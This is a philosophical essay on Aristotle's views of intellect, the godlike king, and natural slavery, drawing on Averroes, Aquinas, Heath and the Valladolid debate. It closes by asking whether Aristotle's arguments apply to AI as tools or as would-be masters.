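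If intellect could outlive the body, the stronger identification might still be true. Aristotle discusses this possibility in *On the Soul* III.4–5. He compares the intellect to a writing tablet on which nothing is yet written, because it can take on the form of anything we can think about. He infers that it has no bodily organ, since an organ would have qualities of its own, such as warmth, that would interfere with taking on those forms. He also observes that we hear badly just after a very loud noise, but thinking about something highly intelligible leaves us better able to think about other things.

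In *De Anima* III.5, Aristotle distinguishes two intellects. He reasons that everything in nature involves a matter that can become things of a certain kind and a cause that makes them, as a craft makes things from its material, so the soul must contain both. One intellect becomes all things, and the other makes all things, as light turns potential colours into actual ones. The second, which scholars call the active intellect, is separate, unaffected and unmixed, and its essence is activity. Once separated, it alone is deathless and everlasting. Aristotle adds that we do not remember, because the active intellect is unaffected while the passive intellect perishes, and that "without this, nothing thinks".

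Aristotle mentions the active intellect nowhere else, and these fifteen or so lines may be the most disputed in his works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Active Mind of De Anima iii 5* (2020), even the closing words can be read in four ways, because "this" may refer to the active or the passive intellect, and the Greek for "nothing" may be the subject or the object of "thinks".

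Scholars disagree above all about whether the chapter describes a human intellect or god's. Those who think it is human point to *On the Soul* II.1, where Aristotle says that some parts of the soul may be separable because they are not the actuality of any body, and to *Metaphysics* XII.3, where he says that intellect may survive death although the whole soul probably cannot. Those who think it is god's reply that Aristotle describes it in the language he uses for the unmoved mover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the chapter's wording cannot settle the question.

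The chapter contains good evidence for each side. Aristotle says that the two intellects are present "in the soul", which is an odd way to introduce god. But he also says that the active intellect is always thinking, which is true of god but seems false of humans, since they sleep.

Even if the active intellect is human, we would recognize little of what survives as ours. In III.7 Aristotle says that the soul never thinks without an image, and images come from perception, which needs a body. In I.4 (408b25–29) he says that memory and love belonged to the composite that has perished, not to the intellect. An intellect without memories, images or affections could not recall whose it had been, and it would keep very little that distinguished one person from another.

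### Averroes and Aquinas

Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century philosopher whom Latin readers called Averroes, concluded that the intellect that receives forms, like the active intellect, is a single eternal substance shared by all human beings. He came to this view gradually. Richard C. Taylor explains that in his earlier commentaries on *On the Soul*, Ibn Rushd gave each person a separate receptive intellect and made only the active intellect common to everyone.

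Averroes made this change to explain how people can share knowledge. If a teacher and a pupil both grasp what a triangle is, they grasp the same thing. He thought this would be impossible if each received it in a separate intellect, because a form received in a particular thing becomes particular, as a shape pressed into a piece of wax becomes the shape of that piece. He explained the differences between people by their images. The teacher and the pupil each have their own images of triangles, through which the one intellect connects with them. According to the Medieval Institute's *New Faculty Book*, Stephen Ogden defends Averroes's interpretation of Aristotle in *Averroes on Intellect*.

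Aquinas attacked Averroes's theory in 1270 in *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas*. He first noted that if intellect is the only immortal part of the soul and all of us share it, then nothing individual remains of anyone after death, and there is nobody to reward or punish. But he wanted to refute Averroes by philosophy and not by faith, so he started from a fact he thought nobody could deny: "this singular man understands". We would never ask about intellect unless we understood things ourselves.

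1. This individual human being understands.
2. That by which a thing first acts is its form, as health is that by which we are healthy.
3. So the intellect by which this human being understands belongs to her form.
4. A human being's form is her soul, and each human being has her own.
5. So each human being has her own intellect.

Averroes has to explain how the shared intellect's act can be the act of a particular person. He links the two through the person's images, from which the intellect takes forms, but Aquinas argues that this link is not enough. When someone stands before a mirror, it is the mirror that reflects, not the person. When someone looks at a coloured wall, the wall's colour is in her sight, but the wall sees nothing. Likewise, if the intellect takes forms from a person's images, it understands those images, but the person understands nothing. Other philosophers had proposed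 that the intellect moves the body as a sailor moves a ship. Aquinas answers that the sailor's understanding belongs to the sailor, not to the sailor and ship together, so on this view too a person such as Socrates would not think.

An Averroist could object that a person, unlike a wall, contributes to what happens, because she calls up her images when she chooses and so decides when to think about triangles. Averroes saw that we can think at will only if the active intellect is in some way our own form, though Taylor finds his account of this equivocal. Aquinas still has the stronger argument, because a person can start an activity and choose its subject without being the one who performs it, as when a reader asks a librarian to find a passage.

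Premise 4 is harder to defend. As with the many unmoved movers, it is unclear what makes my intellect and yours two if they have no matter and are of the same kind. According to *Averroes on Intellect* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ogden examines this Averroist criticism as well as Aquinas's own. Aquinas can say that human souls are many because each is the form of a different body. But he also believes that they remain many after the bodies are gone, which is hard to explain by matter they no longer have.

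The dispute between Averroes and Aquinas reflects a difficulty in Aristotle. The more he separates intellect from the body to explain how it can know everything, the less reason he has to say that it belongs to an individual person. But in *On the Soul* I.4 (408b13–15), he says it is probably better to say that the human being pities, learns or thinks with the soul than that the soul does these things. Aquinas is closer to this view than Averroes is.

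### From impersonal intellect to replaceable people

If Averroes is right that all humans share one intellect, and if intellect is also what makes human beings valuable, then a person is valuable as a place where that shared intellect operates.

1. What is valuable in a human being is the activity of intellect.
2. This activity has the same value whoever takes part in it.
3. So nothing of value is lost when something else replaces a human being, as long as intellect is at least as active afterwards.

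Averroes did not argue this. On his theory, the shared intellect depends on images that living people supply. It therefore needs human beings, which gives the species some protection, but any individual can be replaced. His theory also makes X.7's identification of each person with intellect very strange, because if each of us were the intellect, and there were only one intellect, we would all be the same person.

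Aquinas's reply undermines one reason for accepting premise 2. If the individual does the thinking, her death is the loss of a thinker, not just of a place where thinking happened. But the reply does not refute the premise. A coin belongs to someone, but it is worth the same whoever owns it. Similarly, someone could grant that each person has her own intellect and still care only about how much understanding there is. To answer this view, we have to ask whom the understanding is good for.

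### Becoming someone else

Aristotle considers that question in IX.4 (1166a19–23), in the same lines that identify us with intellect. Existence is good to the good person, he writes, and everyone wishes good things for himself. But nobody would choose to have everything on condition of first becoming someone else, "for even now God possesses the good". If I only wanted somebody to possess the good, I would have nothing left to wish for, since god already has it. I want it for myself, and only while I remain whatever I am.

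In VIII.7 (1159a5–12), Aristotle asks whether we wish our friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods. The question arises because friendship cannot survive too great a distance. The gods surpass us so far that we do not expect to be their friends, so a friend who became a god would be lost to us. Aristotle answers that we wish a friend good for his own sake, not ours, so he must remain the sort of being he is. One translation limits our wish to "the greatest goods compatible with his remaining a human being". Aristotle adds that we may not wish our friends even all of these, since each person wishes good things most of all for himself.

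These passages are compatible with the call to become immortal, because Aristotle tells us to do so only as far as we can. A woman who learns astronomy at sixty has come closer to god and is still herself. The same would be true if she took a drug that sharpened her memory, and X.7 gives her a reason to want such improvements.

A more radical enhancement is harder to judge, such as a man becoming a mind without a body, with no need of images, sleep or company. IX.4 counts against this only if the resulting mind would be someone else, as it would be if he is a composite. If he is simply his intellect, he might survive the change and be better off. VIII.7 is stricter because it requires the friend to remain human, though for Aristotle the two conditions coincide, since Socrates could not stop being human and still exist. Neither passage specifies how much a person can change before reaching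 the limit. Aristotle says that when friends grow unequal, much can be taken away and the friendship remain, but no exact line can be drawn. The same is probably true of a person who improves himself gradually.

The two passages bear more strongly on being replaced by something better, which does not raise this uncertainty. If a wiser and happier being takes a woman's place, she does not become that being, and its happiness will be no more hers than god's is now. A friend who wished her well for her own sake could not wish for this, and nobody could recommend it to her as an improvement in her life.

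People sometimes give up their lives for others, and parents often hope that their children will surpass them. Aristotle admires such generosity. In *Book 9* (IX.8), he says that the good person will die for his friends and his country if he must. But he thinks that this person also gains, because he chooses one great and noble action over many trivial ones, and that action is his own. Someone whom a superior being merely pushes aside performs no noble action. A mother who hopes that her son will be wiser than she is wants his good as well as her own, but she does not suppose that his wisdom would compensate her for being removed.

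A stranger who cared about neither the woman nor her replacement might still prefer the world with more understanding in it. Aristotle does not refute this preference, because he is describing what we wish for ourselves and our friends. But the stranger would have to admit that he was asking her to give up her own good and had nothing better to offer her in return.

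## The person of godlike virtue and the right to rule

In Book III of the *Politics*, while discussing who should govern a city, Aristotle also considers what ordinary people should do about someone far better than they are. He first asks which kinds of superiority give anyone a claim to govern.

Aristotle says in III.12 that the best flute should go to the best flute-player, even if others far surpass him in birth and beauty, and even if these are greater goods than flute-playing. A claim to office must likewise rest on something a city needs to exist or to be well run, such as wealth, free birth, justice or courage. If every kind of superiority counted, some amount of height would be worth as much as some amount of virtue, and we could measure any good against any other, which he denies. So even if understanding is a greater good than political skill, it does not follow that whoever understands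 most should rule. Understanding the heavens would not by itself give Thales or Anaxagoras a claim to office.

### A god among human beings

In III.13 (1284a3–b34), Aristotle supposes that one person, or a handful, surpasses everyone else so far in virtue and political ability that the others' combined virtue and ability bear no comparison. Such a person is no longer part of the city, because it would be unjust to treat him as an equal. He is like "a God among men". Laws are for people equal in birth and ability, and men like this are themselves a law. Anyone who tried to legislate for them would get the answer the lions gave the hares in a fable by Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates, when the hares demanded equality for all the beasts. Aristotle leaves out the answer, "where are your claws and teeth?", which Vander Waerdt supplies in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime*.

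A city can deal with such people by getting rid of them. Democracies used ostracism, which banished a prominent citizen for some years, and Aristotle says that tyrants and oligarchies do much the same. When the tyrant Thrasybulus sent to Periander for advice, Periander said nothing and cut off the tallest ears of corn in a field until the crop was level. Aristotle finds some justice in the practice. He points out that a painter will not leave a foot out of proportion, however beautiful it is, and a chorus-master will not admit a singer who is louder or better than the rest. But he thinks it would be better to design a constitution that never needs this remedy, and he complains that cities have used it for factional ends.

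The best city is an exception, as Vander Waerdt emphasizes, because it exists to make its citizens good and can hardly expel a man for his goodness. The citizens cannot rule over him either, since that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus, so everyone must obey him gladly and make him king for life. In III.17 Aristotle adds that it would be wrong to kill or exile such a man, or to make him take his turn at obeying. One reason he gives is that the man stands to the others as a whole to a part.

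Aristotle concludes from that comparison only that the superior man should rule permanently. Someone could draw a much harsher conclusion, since a surgeon may cut off a foot to save the body, but the comparison does not support much more than Aristotle's own. A body that loses its feet, hands and organs no longer exists, so preserving the body means looking after them. And the king is not literally the whole city, because the city could survive his death.

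Aristotle returns to the case in VII.14 (1332b16–27), while planning his own best city. If some people excelled the rest as much as we suppose gods and heroes do, first in body and then in soul, it would be better for them always to rule. Jowett's translation calls such superiority "unattainable", though the Greek means, more mildly, that it is not easy to find. Aristotle cites the explorer Scylax's report that kings in India do excel their subjects in this way. Rulers elsewhere do not, so the citizens should take turns ruling. Age makes this easier, since nobody resents obeying when young if he expects to govern later.

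The passage in VII.14 adds a condition missing from III.13, that the rulers' superiority must be beyond dispute and obvious to their subjects. Aristotle has a practical reason to care about this, because he thinks no government lasts if its subjects find it unjust. Someone whose superiority was real but recognizable only to himself would not meet the condition.

### The judgement of the many and the rule of law

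The godlike person has to surpass everyone else combined because of an argument in III.11. Aristotle writes that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a feast that many people contribute to is better than one that a single person pays for. They are better judges of music and poetry, for example, because different people understand different parts and together they understand the whole. He does not extend this to every crowd, since he says some people are hardly better than beasts.

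Scholars disagree about why the many do better. According to Riesbeck, in *Aristotle on Political Community*, Cammack and Lane take the argument to be about quantity, with the many having more virtue in total, just as they may have more money in total. Riesbeck thinks that variety matters too, and the example of the poetry judges supports him. If he is right, a single person would need both great virtue and the ability to notice everything that each of the many notices in order to outdo them. Riesbeck also reports David Keyt's point that the argument seems to require a ruler to govern better than any other group, including groups to which he belongs. A brilliant king might fail this test because he would govern better with a council.

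An expert might object that only doctors can judge doctors. Aristotle replies that the user of a house judges it better than the builder does, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. This reply is stronger than the one about numbers because it does not depend on the size of the gap in skill. However much a ruler knows, his subjects know what it is like to live under his decisions. Aristotle does not apply the point to the godlike king, but it gives such a king a reason to listen to his subjects.

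In III.15 he adds that a large number of people are harder to corrupt, as a large quantity of water is harder to pollute than a little. One man may lose his temper and judge badly, but a whole assembly is unlikely to do so at once. The history of the Athenian assembly gives some reason to doubt this. The case for law in III.16 is that desire, like a wild beast, perverts even the best rulers, while "law is reason unaffected by desire". Another argument is that doctors who fall ill call in other doctors, because they do not trust their judgement when their own interests are at stake.

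Aristotle attributes the case for law to people who think it unnatural for one man to have absolute power over his equals. He answers in III.17 that this may be true in some cases and not in others. Their objection holds among equals, but it doesn't apply to the godlike person, who has none.

This answer meets the complaint about fairness better than the worry about desire. A man may be far better than his neighbours and still be capable of anger. Aristotle could say that perfect virtue includes the right desires, but the subjects would have to trust that these never changed. In III.15 he raises two more problems that the king's virtue does not solve. The king will probably leave his power to his children, who may be no better than anyone else, and he will need guards to enforce his decisions. Aristotle wants a king who rules under law to have a force stronger than any individual or small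 group but weaker than the people, but he sets no such limit for a king who is himself the law.

### What kind of virtue the king has

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.1, Aristotle lists three states of character to avoid (vice, lack of self-control and brutishness) and looks for the opposite of each. The opposite of brutishness is a virtue above the ordinary, a "heroic and divine kind of virtue". His example is Hector, whose father Priam said that he seemed the child of a god. Aristotle notes that people say humans become gods through an excess of virtue, and adds that godlike men are rare.

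Vander Waerdt identifies this godlike virtue with the virtue of the king in the *Politics*, and takes it to differ in kind from both moral and philosophical virtue. He relies on Aristotle's statement that the others' virtue is not "comparable" with the king's. He takes "comparable" in the strict sense of the *Physics*, which rules out comparing a pen's sharpness with a wine's. On this reading, the many cannot outweigh the king by adding up their virtues.

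But if the two virtues are not comparable in this strict sense, the king's cannot be greater than theirs either, and he loses his claim to rule. Aristotle also says in III.17 that the king's virtue surpasses everyone else's, which suggests that he has more of the same kind of virtue. Reed supports this reading in *Degrees of virtue in the Nicomachean Ethics*, where he argues that heroic virtue is ordinary human virtue in the highest degree. Priam praises Hector as exceptionally good, not as good in some way closed to other people. J. O. Urmson and John Cooper doubt that Aristotle had any real condition in mind, and think he only wanted an opposite for brutishness. Reed answers that Aristotle calls such people rare, which implies that there are some.

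Reed's reading is the more natural one, and it means subjects can judge their king by standards they already understand. If he breaks promises or takes what belongs to others, they need not wonder whether he is showing a higher virtue that they can't understand.

The king's virtue, whether it differs in kind or in degree, is not theoretical wisdom. Reed rejects the suggestion that heroic virtue is the excellence of contemplation described in Book X, because Aristotle lists heroic virtue among states of character. Vander Waerdt cites a fragment of Aristotle's lost work *On Kingship*, preserved by the orator Themistius, in which Aristotle corrects Plato's demand that philosophers become kings. Aristotle says that a king does not need to philosophize, and would be hindered by it, but should listen to those who do. Plato had to compel his philosophers to govern, because they were happier thinking.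 Vander Waerdt suggests that Aristotle avoids this problem with a king whose happiness lies in great deeds, and who therefore gives up nothing he would prefer to ruling.

### Whether citizens could have such a king

Aristotle's praise of kingship is hard to reconcile with his account of the city as a community of free and equal people who take turns governing. Scholars of the *Politics* have called the two incompatible for over a century, according to the abstract of Riesbeck's 2012 dissertation, *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics*. Bielskis (2023), in *The Best Constitution for the Flourishing Lives*, agrees that they conflict and thinks shared rule should take precedence. Aristotle defines a citizen as someone who shares in judging and holding office, and he calls practical wisdom the one virtue peculiar to a ruler. So people who always obey cannot fully exercise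 a virtue that belongs to a good human life.

Vander Waerdt sees the loss but thinks the citizens gain more than they give up, because the best city is devoted to leisure and to the enjoyment of music, poetry and thought, and politics interrupts these activities. A king who took over government would be doing everyone else a favour. This argument is persuasive for people who find political work tedious, but it does not remove Bielskis's objection. Citizens could still use practical wisdom in running their households and their own lives, but even a king who governed for their good would be withholding part of that good, which is a share in the largest decisions affecting them.

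Riesbeck defends Aristotle's consistency. He denies that taking part in government is a necessary part of living well, but argues that justice normally requires it because free people have a claim to share in rule. That claim depends on merit, so someone of sufficiently greater merit could defeat it.

Many of these difficulties would matter less if Aristotle never meant the case seriously. Riesbeck comes close to treating it as hypothetical when he says that such people are "exceedingly rare", and that mentioning them strengthens the argument for the many by showing what it would take to defeat it. But he also insists that if such a person existed, Aristotle's standards of justice would require giving him power. The fable might even be ironic, since the lions appeal to claws and teeth, which are signs of force and not of virtue. It could be hinting that claims to superiority usually rest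 on force. However, Aristotle repeats his conclusion in III.17 and VII.14, where there is no fable and no obvious joke. He seems to mean what he says about the godlike person and to doubt that his readers will meet one.

### The shepherd and the sheep

Even a king with no equal has to rule for his subjects' benefit. As Bielskis explains, Aristotle argues in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.10 that a true king surpasses his subjects in every good and needs nothing more, so he will look to their interests, whereas a tyrant looks to his own. The king resembles Aristotle's god in lacking nothing, but he actively helps those below him. The argument depends on the king having enough, and Aristotle would call a superior person a tyrant if he exploited his subjects for land or money.

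In VIII.11 Aristotle writes that a good king cares for his subjects' well-being "as a shepherd does for his sheep". The comparison could also suggest that a king may exploit his subjects. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus points out that shepherds fatten sheep for the table (343b), and Aristotle himself says in the *Politics* that tame animals exist for our use and food. But later in VIII.11 he denies that there is any friendship or justice between a man and his ox, though he thinks both exist between a king and his subjects. So the king resembles a shepherd in caring for those below him, but he may not use them as a shepherd uses sheep.

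Nothing in these passages implies that the king's life is worth more than his subjects' lives, or that he may sacrifice them to improve his own. Aristotle says in III.17 that it would be wrong for the city to kill the superior man, but he does not give that man a right to kill his subjects. Such a right would be hard to reconcile with the basis of the king's claim to rule. Aristotle calls justice a social virtue that brings all the others with it, so a king who killed his subjects for his own advantage would lack the virtue that entitled him to rule.

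The subjects have little protection beyond the king's virtue, since no law binds him. They can appeal to justice, which Aristotle says in Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* seems to exist between any human being and anyone else able to share in law or make an agreement. The godlike king is above the law, but he is human and can make agreements. Aristotle does not say whether people could expect justice from a superior being that was not human.

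## Natural slavery and rule based on reasoning ability

The godlike king rules free people for their benefit. In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle defends a harsher kind of rule, the rule of masters over slaves. He is answering critics who thought that slavery rests only on law and force and is therefore unjust. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019), slaves in Athens, most of them foreigners, considerably outnumbered male citizens.

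### The argument of *Politics* I

In I.4 Aristotle defines a slave as a living tool. A ship's pilot uses a lifeless tool, the rudder, and a living one, the lookout, and a household also needs both kinds. We use some tools, such as shuttles, to make other things, while we simply use others, such as beds and clothes. Because Aristotle takes life to be action and not production, he groups the slave with the bed, as something that helps the master to live. He adds that the slave belongs wholly to the master, who does not belong to the slave in return.

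This definition leaves open whether anyone ought to be a slave. Aristotle addresses that question in I.5 with roughly the following argument.

1. In every whole made of parts, one part rules and another obeys, and this is natural and good for both.
2. The soul rules the body in this way, and humans rule tame animals, which are safer for it.
3. Some people differ from others as much as body differs from soul, or animals from humans. The best they can do is bodily work, and they can follow reason but do not possess it.
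4. So these people are slaves by nature, and it is better for them to have a master.

Premise 3 comes from 1254b16–23, where Aristotle adds that the other animals cannot even follow reason. In I.13 he specifies that a slave has no deliberative part of the soul at all, a woman has one that lacks authority, and a child has one that is undeveloped (1260a12–14).

Aristotle claims that master and natural slave have the same interest, because the master foresees what needs to be done and the slave has the strength to do it. In I.6 he calls the slave a living but separate part of the master's body. In III.6, however, he says that a master rules mainly for his own benefit and benefits the slave only incidentally, since he loses his slave if the slave dies.

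The comparison with a body is misleading because a slave, unlike a hand, has a life apart from his master. The master can sell him, and he then goes on living in another household, so what is good for one of them can be bad for the other.

### Shuttles that weave by themselves

Aristotle explains why people want slaves in I.4 (1253b33–1254a1). He imagines that every tool could do its own work, either on command or by seeing in advance what to do, like the moving statues of Daedalus or the tripods of Hephaestus, which in Homer enter the gods' assembly by themselves. If shuttles wove and plectrums played lyres in this way, he says, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

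So people wanted slaves for their labour. If slavery existed for the good of the slaves, a loom that worked by itself would be no reason to give it up. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, concludes that if machines did the work, nobody would have a reason to take natural slaves captive, and that masters have no duty to enslave people merely to improve their lives.

### Where the argument breaks down

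Aristotle admits that we cannot identify natural slaves by looking at them. He says nature aims to give slaves strong bodies and free people upright ones, but "the opposite often happens", and the beauty of a soul is harder to see than that of a body. In I.6 he also concedes that the law enslaves some people who are not slaves by nature, since people of the highest rank may be captured in an unjust war. His own theory therefore implies that some actual slavery was unjust. But he offers no test for identifying who was wrongly enslaved, and a master would always have a motive to assume that his own slaves were natural ones.

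Aristotle also recommends in VII.10 that masters hold out freedom as a reward to all slaves. He promises to explain why later, but the *Politics* as we have it contains no explanation. If slavery is good for natural slaves, freeing them should harm them. Heath answers that the hope of freedom makes slaves work better, and that a shorter period of willing service to a good life is worth more, even to the slave, than a longer period of grudging service. He adds that freed slaves usually remained dependent on their former masters. Heath's answer reconciles the advice with the claim that slavery benefits natural slaves, but it fits less well with Aristotle's will, which Heath also cites. There Aristotle asks his heirs not to sell the slaves who looked after him, and to free them at the right age if they deserve it, which sounds as if he was grateful to them and thought they would be better off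 free.

Friendship raises another problem. In *Politics* I.6 Aristotle says that a master and a natural slave are friends. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.11 he says that nobody can be friends with a slave as a slave, any more than with a tool, but one can be friends with him as a human being, because he can share in law and make agreements. Heath sees no contradiction. A slave keeps whatever he is entitled to as a human being, so a master who promised him freedom for good service and then broke the promise would wrong him.

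Distinguishing the slave from the human being makes sense when slavery is only a legal status, just as a ship's captain may be a sailor's officer on deck and his friend on shore. It makes less sense for a *natural* slave, whose slavery is supposed to lie in his soul and not just in his position. If he can understand an agreement and keep it for months, he can also plan his conduct, so it is hard to believe that he cannot deliberate.

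Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, quotes Bernard Williams's verdict that Aristotle's defence is "a disaster".

### What the natural slave is supposed to lack

Heath tries to find a version of the theory that Aristotle could have believed. Aristotle thought that most non-Greeks were natural slaves, but he credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and knew that the Babylonians were good astronomers. He also knew that the Persian king Xerxes had organized an invasion of Greece. He could not have thought that such people were unable to reason.

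Heath therefore limits the defect to one part of practical reason, which he calls global deliberation, the ability to fit a particular aim into a good life as a whole. Suppose I see a hungry man, want to do something fine by helping him, and notice some food nearby. The food belongs to somebody else, so I should look for another way to help. On Heath's account, natural slaves can have fine aims and find means to them, but they cannot bring all the relevant considerations together and act on the result. Heath compares this with his own difficulty with puzzles about rotating shapes, which he cannot solve, though he understands the answer when someone shows it to him.

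To explain the defect, Heath turns to *Politics* VII.7, where Aristotle says that people in the cold parts of Europe have plenty of spirit (*thumos*) but little intelligence, while Asians are intelligent but lack spirit. The Greeks, who live in between, have both. Spirit is the source of anger, fear and attachment to friends. Heath suggests that people with too much of it act before they have finished thinking, while people with too little easily come to treat a fine action as a means to some reward.

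This theory is more plausible than one in which slaves cannot reason at all, though Heath has to treat Aristotle's statement that they have no deliberative part as shorthand. The appeal to climate also seems to conflict with hereditary slavery in Athens, since a child born there to foreign slaves would grow up in the climate that is supposed to produce free people.

If Heath is right, a natural slave may understand the heavens better than his master. This is hard to reconcile with *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8, where happiness extends as far as contemplation. Aristotle says that Egyptian priests had the leisure to develop mathematics, so some of them presumably contemplated it, yet in *Politics* III.9 he denies that slaves can share in happiness. Heath explains this exclusion by arguing that happiness requires virtuous action, which requires deliberated choice. That accounts for why slaves lack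 the happiness of moral virtue, but not so clearly for why they lack the happiness of contemplation.

Heath's reconstruction also helps explain why many critics regard the theory as a rationalization. Aristotle thought that citizens needed leisure to become virtuous, that other people's labour had to provide it, and that enslaving naturally free people would be unjust. So a good human life was possible only if natural slaves existed, and since nature does nothing in vain, Heath thinks Aristotle could reasonably have concluded that their existence was for the better. Ober and Tasioulas describe much the same reasoning less charitably. They think Aristotle could not see how to create a just society without living tools, so he "willed them into being" despite what he knew of real slaves.

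The theory suited slave owners, but this does not show that it is false, and Heath finds the charge of ideology too easy to explain much. He suggests ordinary errors of judgement instead, and cites a 1985 experiment in which people's roles in a hierarchy affected how others judged their traits, even though everyone knew the roles had been assigned at random. A Greek who only saw foreigners taking orders might similarly conclude that they could not direct their own lives. But this explanation supports the critics more than Heath suggests, because it means slavery itself produced the apparent evidence for natural slavery.

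### The Valladolid debate

Eighteen centuries later, Spaniards used Aristotle's theory of natural slavery to justify their conquests in the Americas. According to Columbia College's *The New World*, they were citing him by 1512 and continued to do so after the New Laws of 1542 declared the indigenous peoples free. In April 1550 Charles V halted the conquests and had more than a dozen theologians and officials hear both sides at Valladolid. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist who had translated the *Politics*, opened the debate on 15 August with a three-hour speech, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*. He argued that the peoples of the Americas were natural slaves and that Spain had a duty to make war on them. The Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas, who had first gone to the West Indies in 1502, opposed him.

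Sepúlveda had set out his case in *Democrates Alter* (1544), a dialogue that Columbia College excerpts. His spokesman, Democrates, says that jurists use "slavery" to mean a condition imposed by force or law, whereas philosophers use it to mean "inferior intelligence along with inhuman and barbarous customs". He argues that the wise are masters by nature and may justly make war on the slow-witted if they refuse to obey. To support this, he quotes Aristotle's remark in *Politics* I.8 that we may properly hunt men who were born to obey but refuse to.

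Democrates lets nothing count in favour of the people he is judging. The Mexicans had cities, trade and elected kings, but he says this proves only that they are not bears or monkeys. He dismisses their craftsmanship because spiders also make things that no human can copy. He takes their willing obedience to their own kings as a sign that they were born slaves, and their refusal to obey the Spanish as grounds for war.

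The other speaker, Leopold, raises a good objection when he asks whether, if the wiser should always rule, the kingdom of Tunis should pass to a younger prince who is wiser than the heir. Democrates agrees in principle, but replies that doctors leave a disease alone when the cure might kill the patient. By that reasoning he should also have opposed the conquest, since it caused far more upheaval than a disputed succession would, but he exempts established monarchs from the principle and still applies it to foreigners.

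In *In Defense of the Indians*, Las Casas distinguished several meanings of "barbarian" and argued that Aristotle's theory applied only to barbarians without qualification, who are savage, lawless and very rare. In a passage that Salem Press reprints, he granted for the sake of argument that the Indians were barbarians of some sort, and pointed to their large kingdoms, cities, judges and laws. But he also dismissed Aristotle, arguing that Christ commands us to love our neighbour as ourselves.

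Scholars disagree about which of these replies represents Las Casas's real position. Columbia College describes him as reinterpreting Aristotle's criteria, while *The Aristotelian Concept of the Natural Slave in the Spanish Americas* holds that he rejected the concept of the natural slave altogether. The first reply leaves the theory intact and denies that the Indians fit it. The second is stronger, because even someone who could not deliberate would still be a neighbour. Neither reply made the Indians equals, and according to a Macmillan textbook, Las Casas and his supporters described them as innocent children in need of protection and tutelage. The panel declared no winner, and both sides claimed victory.

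### Machines as tools

Aristotle's shuttles that weave by themselves now look less fanciful, and one could read the passage as an argument for AI. If machines do the work, nobody needs slaves, and everyone can have the leisure Aristotle reserved for a few. The working paper *Aristotle on AI* similarly argues that AI may take the slave's place as long as people confine it to a single task and do not let it deliberate or judge.

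Ober and Tasioulas accept only part of this. They would hand dangerous and degrading jobs to machines, but they reject Aristotle's belief that working under someone else's direction corrupts a person. Work can bring achievement, friendship and self-respect, so they do not want machines to do all the weaving. They also think that human beings should choose the right ends and means before using a tool.

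They warn against trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities. If we did build such machines, they say, "we could not morally use them as tools", even if we still had the power to do so. Using them that way would repeat Aristotle's mistake about natural slaves. The systems they knew in 2024 seemed to them to lack real understanding and the ability to question whether a goal was worth pursuing, but they did not rule out that later systems might have both.

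Aristotle's imagined tools see in advance what to do. A machine that could run a household without orders would need a good idea of what matters to the people who live there, and this understanding would make it more like the slave it replaced. It is therefore hard to know how capable to make such a machine.

However, intelligence alone does not explain why slavery is wrong. Enslaving a dull person wrongs him as much as enslaving a brilliant one, because each has a life of his own that can go well or badly. If a machine has no good of its own, as seems true of a helm or a bed, using it does not wrong it, however clever it is. If it has one, using it merely as a tool may be wrong even if it reasons worse than we do. Ober and Tasioulas call the question of what would be good for such a machine "deep and unfathomable". This uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before building one, but it also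 makes us less sure that using one would repeat Aristotle's error.

### Machines as masters

Someone could also use Aristotle's argument against us. Suppose a machine deliberated about human lives so well that we could see why its advice was right but could never have worked it out ourselves, as Heath can follow the solution to a puzzle he couldn't solve. We would then seem to follow reason without possessing it, and the machine would seem to be our natural master.

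Aristotle replies in *Politics* I.13 that natural rulers and subjects cannot differ merely in having more or less of the same virtue, because ruling and obeying differ in kind. He likewise defines a natural slave as someone who lacks the ability to deliberate, so a person who can plan her own life does not become a natural slave just because someone else plans better.

But a passage in I.5 gives some support to the case for the machine. Aristotle says that if some men surpassed others in body as much as the statues of the gods do, everyone would agree that the inferior should be their slaves, and that this would be even more just if the difference were in the soul. Here the size of the gap seems to be enough to justify slavery. This conflicts with what he says about the godlike king, who surpasses everyone else but still may not treat his subjects as slaves.

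Even on this reading, the machine would have to be better than us at judging what is worth doing in a human life. Skill in mathematics, astronomy or engineering would not be enough, because on Heath's account many of Aristotle's natural slaves had these skills. Since practical wisdom concerns the good of the creature that has it, a machine that managed its own affairs perfectly might still give us bad advice.

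A machine of this sort would also have little need for slaves, because it could use shuttles that weave by themselves. This would make our enslavement less likely, but it would not make us safe. Aristotle's master looks after his slave because he needs him, and a master who needed nobody would lose that motive. The slave has one protection that does not depend on being useful. Heath points out that in *Politics* VII.2 Aristotle forbids hunting human beings for food or sacrifice, and Heath takes this to cover natural slaves as well.

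### Whether true premises would save the argument

The obvious objection to Aristotle is that no people are as he describes. Ober and Tasioulas rely mainly on this objection when they say that his theory contradicts what he knew about enslaved people. The objection is good, and it would have been enough to answer Sepúlveda. But if it were the only one, Aristotle's argument would become sound as soon as someone found people who fit his description, or built a machine that reasoned so much better than we do that the description fit us.

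We can test the argument by supposing that somebody fits its description of the slave. Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism* reads Aristotle as describing people with severe congenital impairments, who can understand others and follow simple instructions but cannot deliberate about anything beyond their immediate desires. Some people have such impairments. They may need a guardian to manage their money or decide about their medical treatment, but the guardian has to act for their benefit and may not sell them or keep them to do the housework.

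So premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. Someone's poor deliberation may justify guiding him, but it does not justify owning him. Aristotle could have seen this, because he distinguishes several kinds of rule. Children cannot yet deliberate properly either, and he says that a father should rule them as a king rules, for their good. He would answer that children outgrow this and natural slaves do not. But a lasting need for guidance is a reason to keep guiding someone, and it does not settle who should benefit from the guidance.

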